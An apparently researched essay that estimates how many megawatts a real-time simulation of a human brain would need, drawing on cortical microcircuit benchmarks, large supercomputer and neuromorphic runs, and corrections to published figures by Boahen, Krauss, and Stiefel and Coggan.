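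Better chips account for the rest. Senk and colleagues reason that under Dennard scaling, halving the size of transistors should cut a run's time and energy to a quarter if the program uses all the additional transistors. Results on ordinary processors and graphics chips fit this trend. However, researchers changed their software along with their hardware, so Senk and colleagues could not tell how much each contributed.

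### From a patch of cortex to a brain

AI Impacts' *Brain performance in TEPS* estimates that 0.18 to 6.4 × 10^14 synaptic events occur in a human brain per second, by multiplying 1.8 to 3.2 × 10^14 synapses by 0.1 to 2 spikes per second. Grace's *A new approach to predicting brain-computer parity* (2015) explains that the calculation uses the firing rate of neurons because the rate at which synapses carry spikes had proved too hard to discover. This substitution is accurate only if neurons that fire often have about as many synapses as those that fire rarely. The estimate omits all signalling inside neurons, and AI Impacts regards it as a lower bound on the communication a simulation would need.

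| Hardware | Power at 0.18 × 10^14 events per second | Power at 6.4 × 10^14 events per second |
|---|---|---|
| Processor cluster, 2018 | 179 MW | 6,400 MW |
| One graphics chip, 2018 | 8.5 MW | 300 MW |
| One graphics card, 2023 | 1.3 MW | 47 MW |
| 35 FPGAs, 2023 | 0.9 MW | 31 MW |
| Four Graphcore processors, 2026 | 0.24 MW | 8.4 MW |

The Graphcore figure gives 0.8 to 13 megawatts for the wider range of 3 × 10^14 to 10^15 synapses and firing rates of 0.2 to 1 per second.

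The lower ends of these ranges are probably too low. A machine has to update its neurons at every step whether or not they fire, and its chips leak current all the time. If the neurons fired a tenth as often, the energy per event would rise, because this fixed energy use would be spread over fewer events. None of the benchmarks were run at human firing rates, so the size of this effect is unknown.

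Scaling by neurons avoids having to assume a firing rate for the human brain. The Graphcore processors used 11,362 joules to simulate 15 minutes, or 12.6 joules per biological second. At the same energy per neuron, 86 billion neurons would need 14 megawatts. This is more than the 8.4 megawatts from the other calculation because the benchmark's neurons fire 3.2 times per second, more often than AI Impacts' highest estimate. Both calculations use the same measurement, so their rough agreement isn't evidence that the measurement is right.

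Scaling by neuron count also treats the whole brain as cortex. Most neurons outside the cortex are cerebellar granule cells, which have very few inputs and would need much less energy to simulate. *Unsupervised sleep-like intra- and inter-layer plasticity categorizes and improves energy efficiency* (2026) puts the number of cortical neurons at 16.3 billion, and simulating these alone would need 2.7 megawatts.

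The benchmark also introduces an error in the opposite direction, because it leaves out the work of delivering input from outside the simulated network. A piece of cortex receives much of its input from elsewhere. Lindqvist and Podobas list 1,500 to 2,900 outside connections per neuron, each active eight times per second. The Graphcore run replaced all this input with a constant current, which takes almost no computation. In a whole brain, other simulated neurons would have to supply the input. Delivering it at 13 nanojoules per event would raise the estimate of 14 megawatts to 33, and the estimate of 2.7 megawatts for the cortex to 6. AI Impacts' method is the better of the two because it avoids this problem by multiplying by the total number of synapses.

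A simulator of point neurons might also need fewer events than there are synapses. The 2026 preprint cites measurements in human cortex that found about four synapses in the average connection between two neurons. A point neuron has no branches, so a synapse's position makes no difference, and a programmer could merge the four into one. This could cut the number of events to as little as a quarter, but it would not help in a model with dendrites.

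By any of these calculations, the computer is far less efficient than the brain. Senk and colleagues cite 19 to 760 femtojoules per synaptic event for living tissue (a femtojoule is a millionth of a nanojoule). The Graphcore system uses 17,000 to 700,000 times as much.

### A machine large enough to hold the brain

The 14-megawatt figure is the energy needed for each simulated second, divided by one second. A real machine would draw that much only if it ran at exactly the brain's speed without wasting power, which would be difficult for the Graphcore system. Four of its processors hold one microcircuit. A brain has about 1.1 million times as many neurons, so storing its synapses alone would take about 4.5 million processors. Running as they do in the benchmark, these processors would draw 320 megawatts and simulate the brain at 22.7 times its natural speed.

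Running the simulation only at real-time speed would not allow fewer processors, because the synapses would no longer fit in memory. The processors would be idle 96% of the time, but they could not switch off, since their memory loses its contents without power. If we assume that an idle processor draws 30% of its full power, the machine would need about 106 megawatts. A designer could reduce this by lowering the clock frequency and voltage. The example shows that the hardware with the lowest energy per event may not need the least power for a real-time simulation.

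The RTX 4090 uses nearly six times as much energy per event but has 24 gigabytes of memory, enough for several microcircuits. It runs at 3.7 times the brain's speed, so it could simulate three or four of them in turn and keep up with real time. If the cards could exchange spikes without any extra time or energy, about 300,000 of them would be enough to simulate a brain, and they would draw 79 megawatts.

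### What the meters covered

Senk and colleagues recommend measuring power at the wall socket, so that the result includes memory, power supplies and communication equipment. The SpiNNaker teams did this and also included the cooling fans. The Graphcore figure covers only the four processors and comes from their own power readings, taken ten times per second. It leaves out the host computer, which spent 130 seconds building a table of connections before a simulation that lasted 40 seconds.

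Two studies show how much the choice of boundary matters. Lindqvist and Podobas measured 44.9 watts for their whole board, 2.8 times the 16.3 watts for the FPGA alone. Paolucci, Ammendola and colleagues (2015), in *Power, Energy and Speed of Embedded and Server Multi-Cores*, ran a smaller network of 10,000 neurons and measured the power that two machines drew from the wall. A server used 9.8 microjoules per event and a pair of small embedded boards used 2.2. Subtracting the power each machine drew just after starting up would have cut the server's figure by a factor of four and the boards' by a factor of two.

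If the Graphcore system had a similar overhead, its upper estimate of 8.4 megawatts would become 17 to 34 megawatts at the wall. The factor of two to four comes from measurements, but applying it to this system is a guess. A large installation might have a lower overhead if it shared host computers and power supplies among more processors.

The measurement boundary also affects the ranking. Schöfmann and colleagues used 3.6 times less energy per event than neuroAIx, but they note that the neuroAIx figure includes external memory and other parts of the board. Most of the difference could come from what each team metered. Their comparison with Lindqvist and Podobas is also doubtful. Lindqvist and Podobas reported 21 nanojoules per event for the board and 9 for the FPGA, but multiplying their measured power by the run time and dividing by the benchmark's 9.6 billion events gives 38 and 14. The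 FPGA would then be slightly less efficient than the Graphcore processors instead of slightly more efficient.

### Learning and dendrites

The benchmark's synapses never change, so all of these figures are for a brain that cannot form memories. Paolucci and colleagues' simulator can model learning, but they switched learning off for their energy measurements. A learning rule would have to write a synapse's new strength to memory as well as read the old one, and keep a record of recent spikes to determine when to change it. If it changed a synapse at every event, a reasonable guess is that the energy would double. Senk and colleagues expect learning to make simulations slower than their results suggest, but do not estimate by how much.

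A more detailed neuron model may at first add less to the energy use than its operation count suggests. Most of the arithmetic units are idle while spikes are being delivered, so Lindqvist and Podobas expect that their simulators could run more complex neurons well, as long as these exchange the same spikes and take up no more memory.

Simulating more detailed neurons would quickly use up that spare capacity. Based on the operation counts for Hodgkin-Huxley neurons, five compartments per neuron would add about 9 megawatts, roughly doubling the highest Graphcore estimate. A thousand compartments would add 1.7 gigawatts, and synaptic events would then account for very little of the total. The benchmark contains only point neurons, so it does not measure these additions.

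### Communication between machines

Running the benchmark on more hardware has so far made it less efficient. When Schöfmann and colleagues used eight processors instead of four, the simulation slowed from 22.7 times the brain's speed to at most 15.6 times, because the extra cores had little to compute and spikes had to travel farther. If each processor drew as much power as before, the energy per event almost tripled.

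Wall-socket measurements of ordinary processors show a smaller loss. In a 2018 test, going from 6 processors to 24 nearly doubled the speed but raised the energy per event by 70%. In a 2022 test, going from two processors to four made the simulation 26% faster and raised the energy by 45%. Simula, Pastorelli and colleagues (2018) also found in *Real-time cortical simulations* that the delay in the connections between processors affects both the speed and the energy of a simulation.

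These tests all divided a fixed network among more processors. A whole-brain simulation would add neurons along with the hardware, so the loss should be smaller. Many connections in a real brain are also short, so a programmer could keep many messages local, which the benchmark's random wiring prevents. Rhodes and colleagues expect SpiNNaker to maintain real-time speed as networks grow. They are less optimistic about graphics chips, because the published energy figures come from networks that fit on one chip and probably would not hold for networks spread across several.

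The extra energy needed for communication in a whole-brain simulation is therefore the least certain of the corrections. Doubling the energy would be consistent with the tests on ordinary processors, but those tests used at most 24 processors, and simulating a brain would require hundreds of thousands of chips or more.

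## Checking the estimates against large simulations that have been run

Since 2009, researchers have simulated several networks with more than a billion neurons, three of them with at least as many neurons as a human brain. The machines had thousands of processors, in some cases more than a hundred thousand, so the runs test how much energy communication adds at a scale the cortical microcircuit benchmark cannot reach.

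The teams timed their runs but do not seem to have published metered power. Most of the power figures in the table below are therefore inferred from the power the machine used when running the HPL benchmark, scaled to the number of nodes used (a node is one of the identical computers that make up a supercomputer). The figure for the Fudan University run assumes 400 watts per graphics chip, including its share of the host computer. Processors often wait for data during a brain simulation, so the true power may be lower, perhaps by as much as half. A gigajoule is a billion joules.

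| Year | Machine | Neurons | Synapses | Neuron model | Power, inferred (MW) | Real-time factor | Gigajoules per simulated second, inferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | Dawn (IBM Blue Gene/P) | 1.6 billion | 8.9 trillion | Point | 1.1 | 100 to 1,000 | 0.1 to 1.1 |
| 2012 | Sequoia (IBM Blue Gene/Q) | 530 billion | 137 trillion | Point | 7.9 | 1,542 | 12 |
| 2013 | K computer, random network | 1.73 billion | 10.4 trillion | Point | 11.9 | 2,400 | 29 |
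| 2020 | K computer, cerebellum | 68 billion | few per neuron | Point | 11.9 | 578 | 6.9 |
| 2023 | 14,012 graphics chips (Fudan) | 86 billion | 47.8 trillion | Point | 5.6 | 65 | 0.36 |
| 2025 | Fugaku, mouse cortex | 9 million | 26 billion | Compartments | 27 | 32 | 0.88 |
| 2026 | LineShine | 86 billion | 100 trillion | Point | 34 | not reported | unknown |

### IBM and the K computer

In 2009 a group at IBM led by Dharmendra Modha simulated a network with more neurons than a cat's cortex on Dawn, a supercomputer at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory. The simulation ran 100 to 1,000 times slower than the brain, depending on how often the neurons fired. Its synapses could learn, unlike those in most later runs.

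IBM's 2012 run on Sequoia, at the same laboratory, used software called Compass to simulate a chip that IBM was designing. The run had six times as many neurons as a human brain, but IBM cautioned that it was not a biologically realistic simulation of one. The chip consisted of small blocks, each with 256 neurons and a grid through which 256 inputs could reach them. Sequoia simulated 2.084 billion such blocks. Multiplying that by the 65,536 crossings in each grid gives 1.37 × 10^14, which is IBM's figure for synapses, so the figure includes every possible connection.

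The 2013 run on Japan's K computer used a more conventional model. Each neuron received about 6,000 connections, and the machine took 40 minutes to simulate one second. Several years later, in JARA's *Ready for Exascale*, Markus Diesmann of the Jülich Research Centre said that since 2014 his group's software had been able to simulate about 1% of the brain's neurons with all their connections.

Part of the problem was that simulators of this kind kept an index entry on each node for every neuron in the network, including neurons that sent nothing to that node. They also sent every spike to every node, which then had to discard most of them. Diesmann and his colleagues later changed both. On JUQUEEN, a Blue Gene/Q machine in Jülich, the new software cut the time for one simulated second of a 520-million-neuron network from 28.5 minutes to 5.2 minutes. The hardware was the same, so the energy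 probably fell by about the same proportion.

The K computer also ran a model of the human cerebellum with 68 billion neurons. This network had 39 times as many neurons as the one from 2013 and ran four times as fast on the same number of nodes, so it used about 1/160 as much energy per neuron per simulated second. Most of its neurons were granule cells, which have very few inputs. The cerebellum's regular layers also let the programmers give each node a tile of tissue that communicated mostly with neighbouring tiles.

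### A whole brain on graphics chips

The team at Fudan University in Shanghai simulated 86 billion neurons with an average of about 560 synapses each. According to *Digital Twin Brain*, one simulated second took 65 seconds to run when the neurons fired about 7 times per second, and 78.8 seconds when they fired about 15 times per second. At the lower rate there were 3.3 × 10^14 synaptic events per simulated second, or 1.1 microjoules per event. At the higher rate there were more than twice as many events in 21% more time, and the energy per event fell to 0.6 microjoules.

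These two timings give a first estimate of the energy a simulation uses regardless of activity. If computing time rises linearly with the firing rate, the machine would need 53 seconds for each simulated second even if no neuron fired. At one spike per second it would need 55 seconds, so the energy would fall by only a sixth, while the energy per event would rise about sixfold, to 6.4 microjoules. A line through two points is weak evidence, and other software could use less energy regardless of activity. Even so, the estimate supports the suspicion that the lower ends of the ranges calculated from the microcircuit benchmark are too low.

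The Fudan run also tests both methods of estimating power. It used about 364 million joules per simulated second, so an equally efficient machine would need about 364 megawatts to run the simulation in real time. A single V100 graphics chip running the microcircuit in 2018 used 0.47 microjoules per event. Multiplying that figure by the number of events per simulated second in the Fudan network gives an estimate of 157 megawatts, which is too low by a factor of 2.3.

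Counting operations gives a much less accurate estimate. At five operations per neuron per millisecond and ten per synaptic event, the simulation would need 3.8 × 10^15 FLOP/s, which would draw 63 kilowatts at 60 gigaflops per watt. This is nearly 6,000 times too low. The Fudan chips were less efficient than today's best, but that explains only a small part of the error. Most of it comes from energy use that an operation count leaves out.

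### Mouse cortex with branching neurons

The Fugaku run is the only one in the table whose neurons had branches. It simulated almost ten million neurons in 86 connected regions, according to Dueweke (2025), writing for the Allen Institute, which led the project with Japan's University of Electro-Communications. Each neuron is modeled as a tree of compartments, and the simulation computes the ion flow and voltage in each compartment. The real-time factor, about 32 seconds of computing per simulated second, comes second-hand from a blog post, *Simulation of How Brain Works* (2025).

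*CerebroSim* (Feng, Lyu and colleagues, 2026), a paper about the LineShine run, cites the Fugaku team's figures of 145,728 nodes and an estimated speed of 7.31 petaflops. At that speed, the machine performs 2.3 × 10^17 operations in 32 seconds, or 26 million per neuron per simulated millisecond. The earlier estimate for a Hodgkin-Huxley neuron with a thousand compartments was 1.2 million operations per millisecond. The neurons simulated on Fugaku probably have more kinds of ion channel and need shorter time steps, but the gap still suggests that counts based on textbook equations can be much too low.

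The speed was also only 1/55 of what the same nodes achieve on HPL. Performing the mouse cortex simulation's operations in real time would take 16 megawatts at HPL efficiency, but 877 megawatts at the efficiency of the actual run. At the actual run's energy per neuron, simulating the human cortex's 16.3 billion neurons would take 1.6 terawatts. Human neurons are larger and have more synapses, so the real figure would probably be higher on Fugaku, though El Capitan delivers about four times as many operations per watt.

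Simulations on both Fugaku and LineShine support the argument that HPCG, the benchmark with irregular memory access, predicts a brain simulation's speed much better than HPL does. On Fugaku, the mouse cortex simulation ran at half the HPCG speed of the nodes it used. On LineShine, Feng and colleagues' simulation sustained 24.4 petaflops, which is 1.4 times the HPCG speed of the nodes it used but 1/73 of their HPL speed.

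### The whole-brain run on LineShine

LineShine's network had twice as many synapses as Fudan's and ran on 18,432 of the machine's 22,680 nodes. TOP500 lists 42.2 megawatts for the full machine, or about 34 megawatts for the nodes in use. The main part of the run took roughly 2,900 seconds, so it used about 100 gigajoules. Feng and colleagues do not report how much biological time this covered. If it was one second, LineShine used more than three times as much energy per simulated second as the K computer did in 2013. If it was 100 seconds, LineShine used a little less than three times as much per simulated second as Fudan's simulation.

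The run is still useful because the team varied its size. When they enlarged the network and the machine together, from 144 nodes to 18,432, each node kept 91% of its speed. If each node drew the same power, the machine 128 times as large needed about 10% more energy per neuron. With the time to set up and finish the run included, each node kept 77% of its speed, and the energy per neuron rose by about 30%.

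Feng and colleagues achieved this mainly by changing how spikes travel. The average message in their network is 357 bytes long, but a network link works well only with messages of several kilobytes. Messages this small would use about 4% of a link's capacity if sent individually. The software therefore combines messages going in the same direction and passes them along fixed routes. Spikes in the model also take time to arrive, as real spikes do when they travel along axons. The delay averages 76 time steps, so the machine can send spikes in the background while it computes. These changes made the whole simulation 1.6 to 3.6 times as fast as it was with standard communication routines.

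Végh argued that signal delays limit simulation speed, assuming that processors exchange spikes in bursts at each step. But with axonal delays this long, most spikes don't have to arrive before the next step begins, so nodes can keep computing while spikes are sent. This helps less when each node has too little computation to fill the time spent communicating. For that reason, a simulation of half a brain kept 93% of its efficiency when scaled from 2,304 nodes to 9,216, but only 71% at 18,432.

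### What happened on JUPITER

In early 2026, several news reports connected JUPITER with a simulation of the entire human cortex. Tangermann wrote in *Scientists Preparing to Simulate Human Brain on Supercomputer* that Diesmann's team had shown the previous month that a spiking network with 20 billion neurons and 100 trillion connections could run on JUPITER.

The work behind this claim is *Scalable Construction of Spiking Neural Networks using up to thousands of GPUs* (Golosio, Tiddia and colleagues, 2025). Its largest simulation, run on 1,024 graphics chips of the Italian supercomputer Leonardo, had 230 million neurons and 2.59 trillion synapses, about 1% of the neurons and 3% of the synapses in the reports. Leonardo's operator does not allow larger runs.

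The team estimated how much memory and set-up time bigger networks would need. Four chips each built the share of the network they would hold on a much larger machine, as if thousands of other chips were building the rest. These tests did not simulate any neurons firing. The results suggested that all of Leonardo could hold 35 trillion connections, about a tenth of the number in the human cortex. The team then extrapolated to JUPITER, which has more chips with more memory.

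The figures of 20 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses are therefore inferred from scaling tests, and Golosio and colleagues neither simulated nor constructed a network of that size. The two figures also don't fit the network they tested, in which every neuron has 11,250 inputs. At that ratio, 20 billion neurons would need 225 trillion synapses, and 100 trillion would be enough for only about 9 billion neurons. Golosio and colleagues write in their introduction that their results indicate JUPITER could reach both figures, but in their discussion they claim only the same order of magnitude as the cortex, which the tests support better.

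No report of a completed cortex-scale run on JUPITER appears to have been published as of early October 2026. NVIDIA's *At ISC, JUPITER Shows What Exascale Science Looks Like*, which covers a 2026 supercomputing conference, describes a different brain project that trained an AI model on images of 21 brains to map how their cells are arranged.

### Does efficiency survive the growth in size?

Firing rates are missing for most of the runs, so the next table compares them by energy per neuron and per synapse for each biological second. Dividing the last column by the firing rate gives the energy per synaptic event. The table also includes another network from Golosio and colleagues, a model of 32 visual areas in a macaque's cortex with 4.1 million neurons and 24 billion synapses. It ran on 32 V100 chips, 15 times slower than the brain. The energy figures assume that each chip drew 250 watts,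 as a V100 did in the microcircuit test.

| Simulation | Millijoules per neuron per second | Microjoules per synapse per second |
|---|---|---|
| Microcircuit, four Graphcore processors, 2026 | 0.16 | 0.04 |
| Microcircuit, one V100, 2018 | 6.0 | 1.5 |
| Microcircuit, 24 server processors, 2018 | 125 | 32 |
| Macaque visual areas, 32 V100s | 29 | 5.0 |
| Fudan whole brain | 4.2 | 7.6 |
| IBM on Dawn | 70 to 700 | 13 to 130 |
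| IBM on Sequoia | 23 | 89 |
| K computer, random network | 16,500 | 2,750 |
| K computer, cerebellum | 100 | not calculated |
| Mouse cortex on Fugaku | 97,000 | 34,000 |

Energy per synapse varies by a factor of nearly a million, and the size of the simulation explains little of that variation. The mouse cortex simulation was the smallest of the supercomputer runs but used the most energy per synapse, because its neurons had so many compartments. Among the point-neuron runs, the K computer's random network used the most energy per synapse, about 360 times as much as Fudan's simulation. Its hardware was ten years older, its synapses could learn, and its software distributed spikes inefficiently.

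The macaque model and the LineShine scaling test come closest to isolating the effect of size. For the macaque model, going from one V100 to 32 roughly tripled the energy per synapse, although the two simulations used different software and probably had different firing rates. In the LineShine test, going from 144 nodes to 18,432 added about 10%. Most of the loss in efficiency therefore seems to occur when a network first spreads over several computers and its spikes have to travel between them. After that, the machine can grow a great deal with little increase in energy per synapse, as long as the network grows with it.

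Fudan's energy per event is 2.3 times that of a single V100, which fits this pattern, though the figure depends on the assumed 400 watts. A factor of two to three is therefore a better-supported allowance for communication than the doubling suggested by tests with at most 24 processors. Multiplying the Graphcore system's 14 megawatts for a whole brain by this factor gives 28 to 42 megawatts, not including the host computers and power supplies.

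### Neuromorphic machines

Neuromorphic computers are supposed to avoid much of this waste by keeping memory next to the circuits that use it and working only when spikes arrive. Their makers usually advertise the most neurons a machine can hold when each neuron is simple and has few connections. The machine could simulate far fewer neurons in a realistic piece of cortex.

SpiNNaker, at the University of Manchester, has about a million cores on 1,200 circuit boards. Its designers aimed to simulate a billion neurons in real time, or about a thousand per core. But Rhodes and colleagues needed 12 boards and 580 watts to run the microcircuit's 77,169 neurons in real time. At that density, the whole machine would hold 100 microcircuits and draw 58 kilowatts. That is 7.7 million neurons, less than 1% of the billion its designers aimed for. Simulating a whole brain at the same power per neuron would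 take about 650 megawatts.

The same calculation works for machines whose makers state the number of synapses. The microcircuit has about 3,900 synapses per neuron, so dividing a machine's synapse count by 3,900 gives the number of cortical neurons it can hold.

| Machine | Neurons supported | Synapses supported | Synapses per neuron | Stated power | Neurons with 3,900 synapses each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
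| Intel's Hala Point (2024) | 1.15 billion | 128 billion | 111 | 2.6 kW | 33 million |
| Zhejiang University's Darwin Monkey (2025) | 2 billion | 100 billion | 50 | 2 kW | 26 million |

Holding the brain's 3 × 10^14 to 10^15 synapses would take about 2,300 to 7,800 Hala Points, drawing 6 to 20 megawatts, although 75 machines drawing 195 kilowatts could hold its neurons alone. The result for Darwin Monkey is almost the same. Neither estimate includes the links between machines or comes from a run of a realistic network, so both are less reliable than the microcircuit measurements. Hala Point's main purpose is research on efficient AI, and Intel has said it isn't intended for modelling brains.

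SpiNNaker2, developed in Dresden, has about 150 cores on each chip and around five million in the full system. Its advertised capacity of at least five billion neurons again assumes about a thousand per core. The designers aimed for roughly ten times the first machine's simulation capacity per watt. If they achieved this on the microcircuit, SpiNNaker2 would use about 0.06 microjoules per event, similar to the best graphics cards of 2023 and more than four times the Graphcore figure.

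DeepSouth, announced by Western Sydney University in 2023, uses reconfigurable chips. Its advertised rate is 228 trillion synaptic operations per second, which the university compared to the human brain. This is well within AI Impacts' estimate of the brain's rate of synaptic events, but it doesn't measure how many different synapses the machine can store. neuroAIx, which has 35 reconfigurable chips, used 0.048 microjoules per synaptic event when simulating the microcircuit. At that efficiency, DeepSouth's advertised rate would take 11 megawatts. To reach the same rate with much less power, a machine would have to be far more efficient or simulate something much simpler.

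### Brain-sized and brain-like

The Fudan and LineShine networks are the size of a human brain but do not necessarily work like one. Feng and colleagues divided brain scans into about 20,000 small volumes. They gave each volume a number of neurons proportional to its grey matter and used a second kind of scan to set how strongly the volumes connect. The scans do not show individual neurons, so the software assigned the connections between them at random within these limits and drew each synapse's strength from a bell curve. Two people with similar scans would get nearly interchangeable networks, even if they had entirely different memories.

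The results are correspondingly general. The team plotted the spikes of 5,638 neurons from the part of the cortex that handles touch, and found steadier firing in the normal version of the model than in one meant to represent epilepsy. They acknowledge a mismatch between the output of such simulations and the signals brain scanners record. Synapses in the model cannot learn, because the team thought there was too little biological evidence to set learning rules for a whole brain.

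The other runs have similar limits. In the network that Golosio and colleagues scaled up, any neuron could connect to any other. The mouse cortex on Fugaku has much more realistic cells, but the team simulated it at rest. Tadashi Yamazaki, one of the project's leaders, called the simulation "only the first step". When IBM announced its 2009 run, Henry Markram, who led the competing Blue Brain project, complained that the simulated neurons had no branches and no detailed ion channels.

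The cerebellum model comes closest to performing a brain function. Its builders tested it on a reflex in which the eyes follow a moving scene, and it produced activity patterns like those recorded in animals. This was possible because neuroscientists know the cerebellum's regular wiring well and because the reflex is simple compared with thinking.

More anatomical detail usually means a smaller network. EBRAINS's *Spiking neural networks reach a new level* describes a model of one hemisphere of the human cortex with 3.5 million neurons and 42 billion synapses, a tiny fraction of the real number. The model can still show how activity spreads between regions. Researchers have mapped the fruit fly's brain synapse by synapse, and models of the whole fly brain reproduce the known behaviour of some circuits, according to Zanichelli and colleagues. No one has such a map of a mammal's brain, or has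 recorded more than 90% of the neurons in any animal's brain at once with every spike resolved.

Diesmann expects size itself to matter because, as he told *New Scientist* in remarks reported by Tangermann, large networks can do qualitatively different things from small ones. In the same article, however, the Sussex researcher Thomas Nowotny concludes from the missing data that "we can't actually build brains." These views are compatible, because researchers can use a full-size random network to study whether activity stays stable or how waves spread, even if it contains nothing that a particular brain has learned.

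These runs also need less memory than an emulation would because their wiring is random. LineShine's software can regenerate a synapse from a formula whenever a spike arrives instead of storing it. In a test on 0.78% of the brain, this cut memory use to 22% of the usual amount, while compressing the index alone cut it to 65%. An emulation has to store the actual strength of each synapse, so it could use only the compression and would need about three times as much memory. If memory determines the machine's size, the emulation would also need up to three times as many chips, and the power to run them.

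## Testing published estimates, from ten megawatts to terawatts

The large runs suggest that simulating a human brain in real time would take tens to hundreds of megawatts with point neurons, and roughly a terawatt or more with branching ones. The estimates that journalists and commentators quote often give a total in watts but leave out the neuron model, the speed or the energy per operation. A reader can usually work backwards from the total to the assumptions behind it and compare them with what real machines have achieved.

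### Boahen's ten megawatts

The 10-to-20-megawatt figure that Electricity Forum repeats comes from *The Power of Noise*, a 2009 Discover article about Kwabena Boahen's work at Stanford. Boahen joked that an intelligent robot using ordinary chips would have to carry a small hydroelectric plant. He was building Neurogrid, a neuromorphic computer with a million silicon neurons that he expected to run on less than a watt.

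The article's only reason for the figure is that a desktop computer uses a million times as much energy per calculation as the brain. The whole derivation seems to be multiplying the brain's 10 to 20 watts by a million to get 10 to 20 megawatts. It uses no neuron model or synapse count.

Boahen had already used the factor of a million in a 2005 article for Scientific American, where he wrote that a room-size supercomputer consumes a million times as much power as the brain. That ratio compares total power, while the 2009 version compares energy per calculation. The two ratios can be equal only if the computer and the brain do the same number of calculations per second.

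Boahen's other comparisons from those years give quite different results. His TED talk *A computer that works like the brain* (2007) used the power consumption of IBM's Blue Gene, then the world's fastest supercomputer. The Stanford Daily's *Boahen’s brainchild* (2011) again gives 10 megawatts.

| Year | Boahen's comparison | Power of the computer |
|---|---|---|
| 2005 | A supercomputer uses a million times the power of a 10-watt brain | 10 MW (implied) |
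| 2006 | The brain handles 10^16 synaptic events per second on 10 watts | 1 GW |
| 2007 | Blue Gene processes 10^16 bits per second | 1.5 MW |
| 2009 | A desktop uses a million times the brain's energy per calculation | 10 to 20 MW |
| 2011 | A computer would have to compute as a 10-watt brain does | 10 MW |

Between 2006 and 2009, the estimate fell about a hundredfold, from one gigawatt to 10 megawatts. Three years of hardware progress would explain a factor of perhaps four, so most of the drop must come from a change in what counts as a calculation. At 10^16 synaptic events per second, one gigawatt allows 100 nanojoules per event and 10 megawatts allows one. On the cortical microcircuit benchmark, a V100 graphics chip used 470 nanojoules per event in 2018, and the Graphcore system used 13 in 2026. Sandberg's figure for a single arithmetic operation on a graphics chip is roughly one nanojoule,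 so the 2009 estimate seems to allow one operation per synaptic event and no energy for fetching data.

The figure of 10^16 events per second errs in the opposite direction, since AI Impacts' estimates for the human brain are 16 to 560 times lower. The 10-megawatt estimate was much too low in 2009. Because the two errors partly cancel and hardware has improved, it is now fairly close to the Graphcore system's 14 megawatts for a whole brain, before any allowance for communication and supporting equipment.

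The same Discover article contains the evidence for this. IBM had recently simulated 55 million neurons and 442 billion synapses on 16 racks of a Blue Gene supercomputer, which drew 320 kilowatts. Scaling that power up in proportion to the brain's 3 × 10^14 to 10^15 synapses gives about 220 to 720 megawatts. That would be enough to simulate a brain in real time only if IBM's simulation ran in real time, and the article does not give its speed.

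Boahen's engineers needed far more computing per neuron when they tested their chip design in software. Each silicon neuron had 340 transistors, and a high-end desktop computer could simulate only one of these neurons at a time. Assuming each computer drew 100 watts, simulating 86 billion neurons this way would take 8.6 terawatts. A single magazine article thus supports estimates of 10 megawatts for matching the brain's calculations, several hundred megawatts for simulating simple neurons, and 8.6 terawatts for simulating every transistor in an electronic imitation of a brain.

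This distinction disappeared as the figure spread. Discover had described a robot with a processor as smart as a human brain. Popular Science's *How Much Power Does The Human Brain Require To Operate?* repeated the claim as "at least 10 megawatts", under a subheading about simulating the brain with traditional chips.

### Krauss's ten terawatts

Krauss (2015) wrote in *What, Me Worry?* that a computer with the storage and processing capability of the human mind would need more than 10 terawatts, a million times Boahen's figure. Since the brain uses about 10 watts, computers would have to become 10^12 times as efficient to match it. That is 40 doublings, which would take 120 years at Krauss's assumed rate of one doubling every three years. He concluded that machines were unlikely to compete with consciousness soon.

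Krauss called this a simple physics thought experiment, but his essay contains no brain model, number of operations or speed. Sandberg therefore worked backwards, dividing 10 terawatts by 25 nanojoules, which he took as the average energy per computer operation. This gives 4 × 10^20 operations per second.

The figure of 25 nanojoules seems to be a mistake, however. In an earlier blog post, Sandberg estimated that the world's computers performed about 10^20 operations per second and used one petawatt-hour (10^15 watt-hours) of electricity a year. The world produced about 22 petawatt-hours of electricity a year in total, an average of 2.5 terawatts. Dividing 2.5 terawatts by 10^20 operations per second gives 25 nanojoules, so he appears to have divided all the world's electricity by the number of computer operations. The computers themselves used an average of 0.11 terawatts, or 1.1 nanojoules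 per operation.

With the lower figure, 10 terawatts would power 9 × 10^21 operations per second. This is close to the 10^22 that Sandberg gets by assuming graphics chips, which is also the figure the 2008 roadmap lists for electrophysiology. The most efficient graphics card he mentions used 0.04 nanojoules per operation, which would raise the result to 2.5 × 10^23. Correcting the mistake strengthens Sandberg's objection, because the computing requirement Krauss assumed for the brain was even higher than Sandberg thought.

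Sandberg considers such numbers implausibly high. Only one of the earlier estimates he had collected for the roadmap was in the same range. It came from Paul Thagard, who thought that even individual protein molecules might count as computing elements. Sandberg also points out that graphics chips could already transcribe speech fairly well. If the brain performs 10^22 operations per second, a chip that performs 10^11 does a hundred-billionth as many, which is less than one neuron's share, and people surely use more than one neuron to understand speech.

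This is a good argument against Krauss's claim, which is about the capability of the mind, but it would not work against an estimate for a detailed simulation. Simulating 86 billion neurons at the same energy per neuron as the mouse cortex run on Fugaku would need 8.3 terawatts, so Krauss's total is about right for branching neurons on that hardware.

The 40 doublings would bring the computer's power down to 10 watts, which matters for a robot or an implant but not for a machine connected to the electricity grid. Getting from 10 terawatts to one gigawatt, the output of a large power station, requires a 10,000-fold improvement, or about 13 doublings. At Krauss's rate, this would take 40 years instead of 120. Sandberg prefers a doubling time of 1.57 years, from the historical trend known as Koomey's law, which would shorten this to about 21 years.

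### Stiefel and Coggan's 2.7 gigawatts

Stiefel and Coggan (2023) argue in *The energy challenges of artificial superintelligence* that energy use makes superintelligence highly unlikely with current computer designs. They define superintelligence as any artificial system significantly more intelligent than humans. Unlike Boahen and Krauss, they explain how they reached their figures, so readers can check each step.

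Stiefel and Coggan started from a simulation by the Blue Brain Project, a Swiss effort to model the mouse brain in great biological detail. The simulation used 270 kilowatts for 10 million cortical neurons. They multiplied this by 10 to get 2.7 megawatts for a mouse brain of 100 million neurons, then multiplied that by 1,000 to get 2.7 gigawatts for a human brain.

The Blue Brain simulation took more than eight hours to compute one second of activity, so it ran about 30,000 times slower than a living brain. A 2.7-gigawatt machine would be just as slow. Running it in real time would take about 80 terawatts if power rises in proportion to speed, so 2.7 gigawatts is far too low an estimate for a working artificial brain. Modha corrected for the slowdown in IBM's Sequoia simulation and estimated 12 gigawatts.

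Stiefel and Coggan also correct for speed, but their calculation contains an arithmetic error. They say the brain is 9 × 10^8 times as energy-efficient as the computer, but dividing the computer's 2.7 gigawatts by the 12 watts they use for the brain gives 2.25 × 10^8, a quarter of that. They then multiply by 30,000 and get 2.7 × 10^13 for the full difference in efficiency, when the result should be 6.75 × 10^12.

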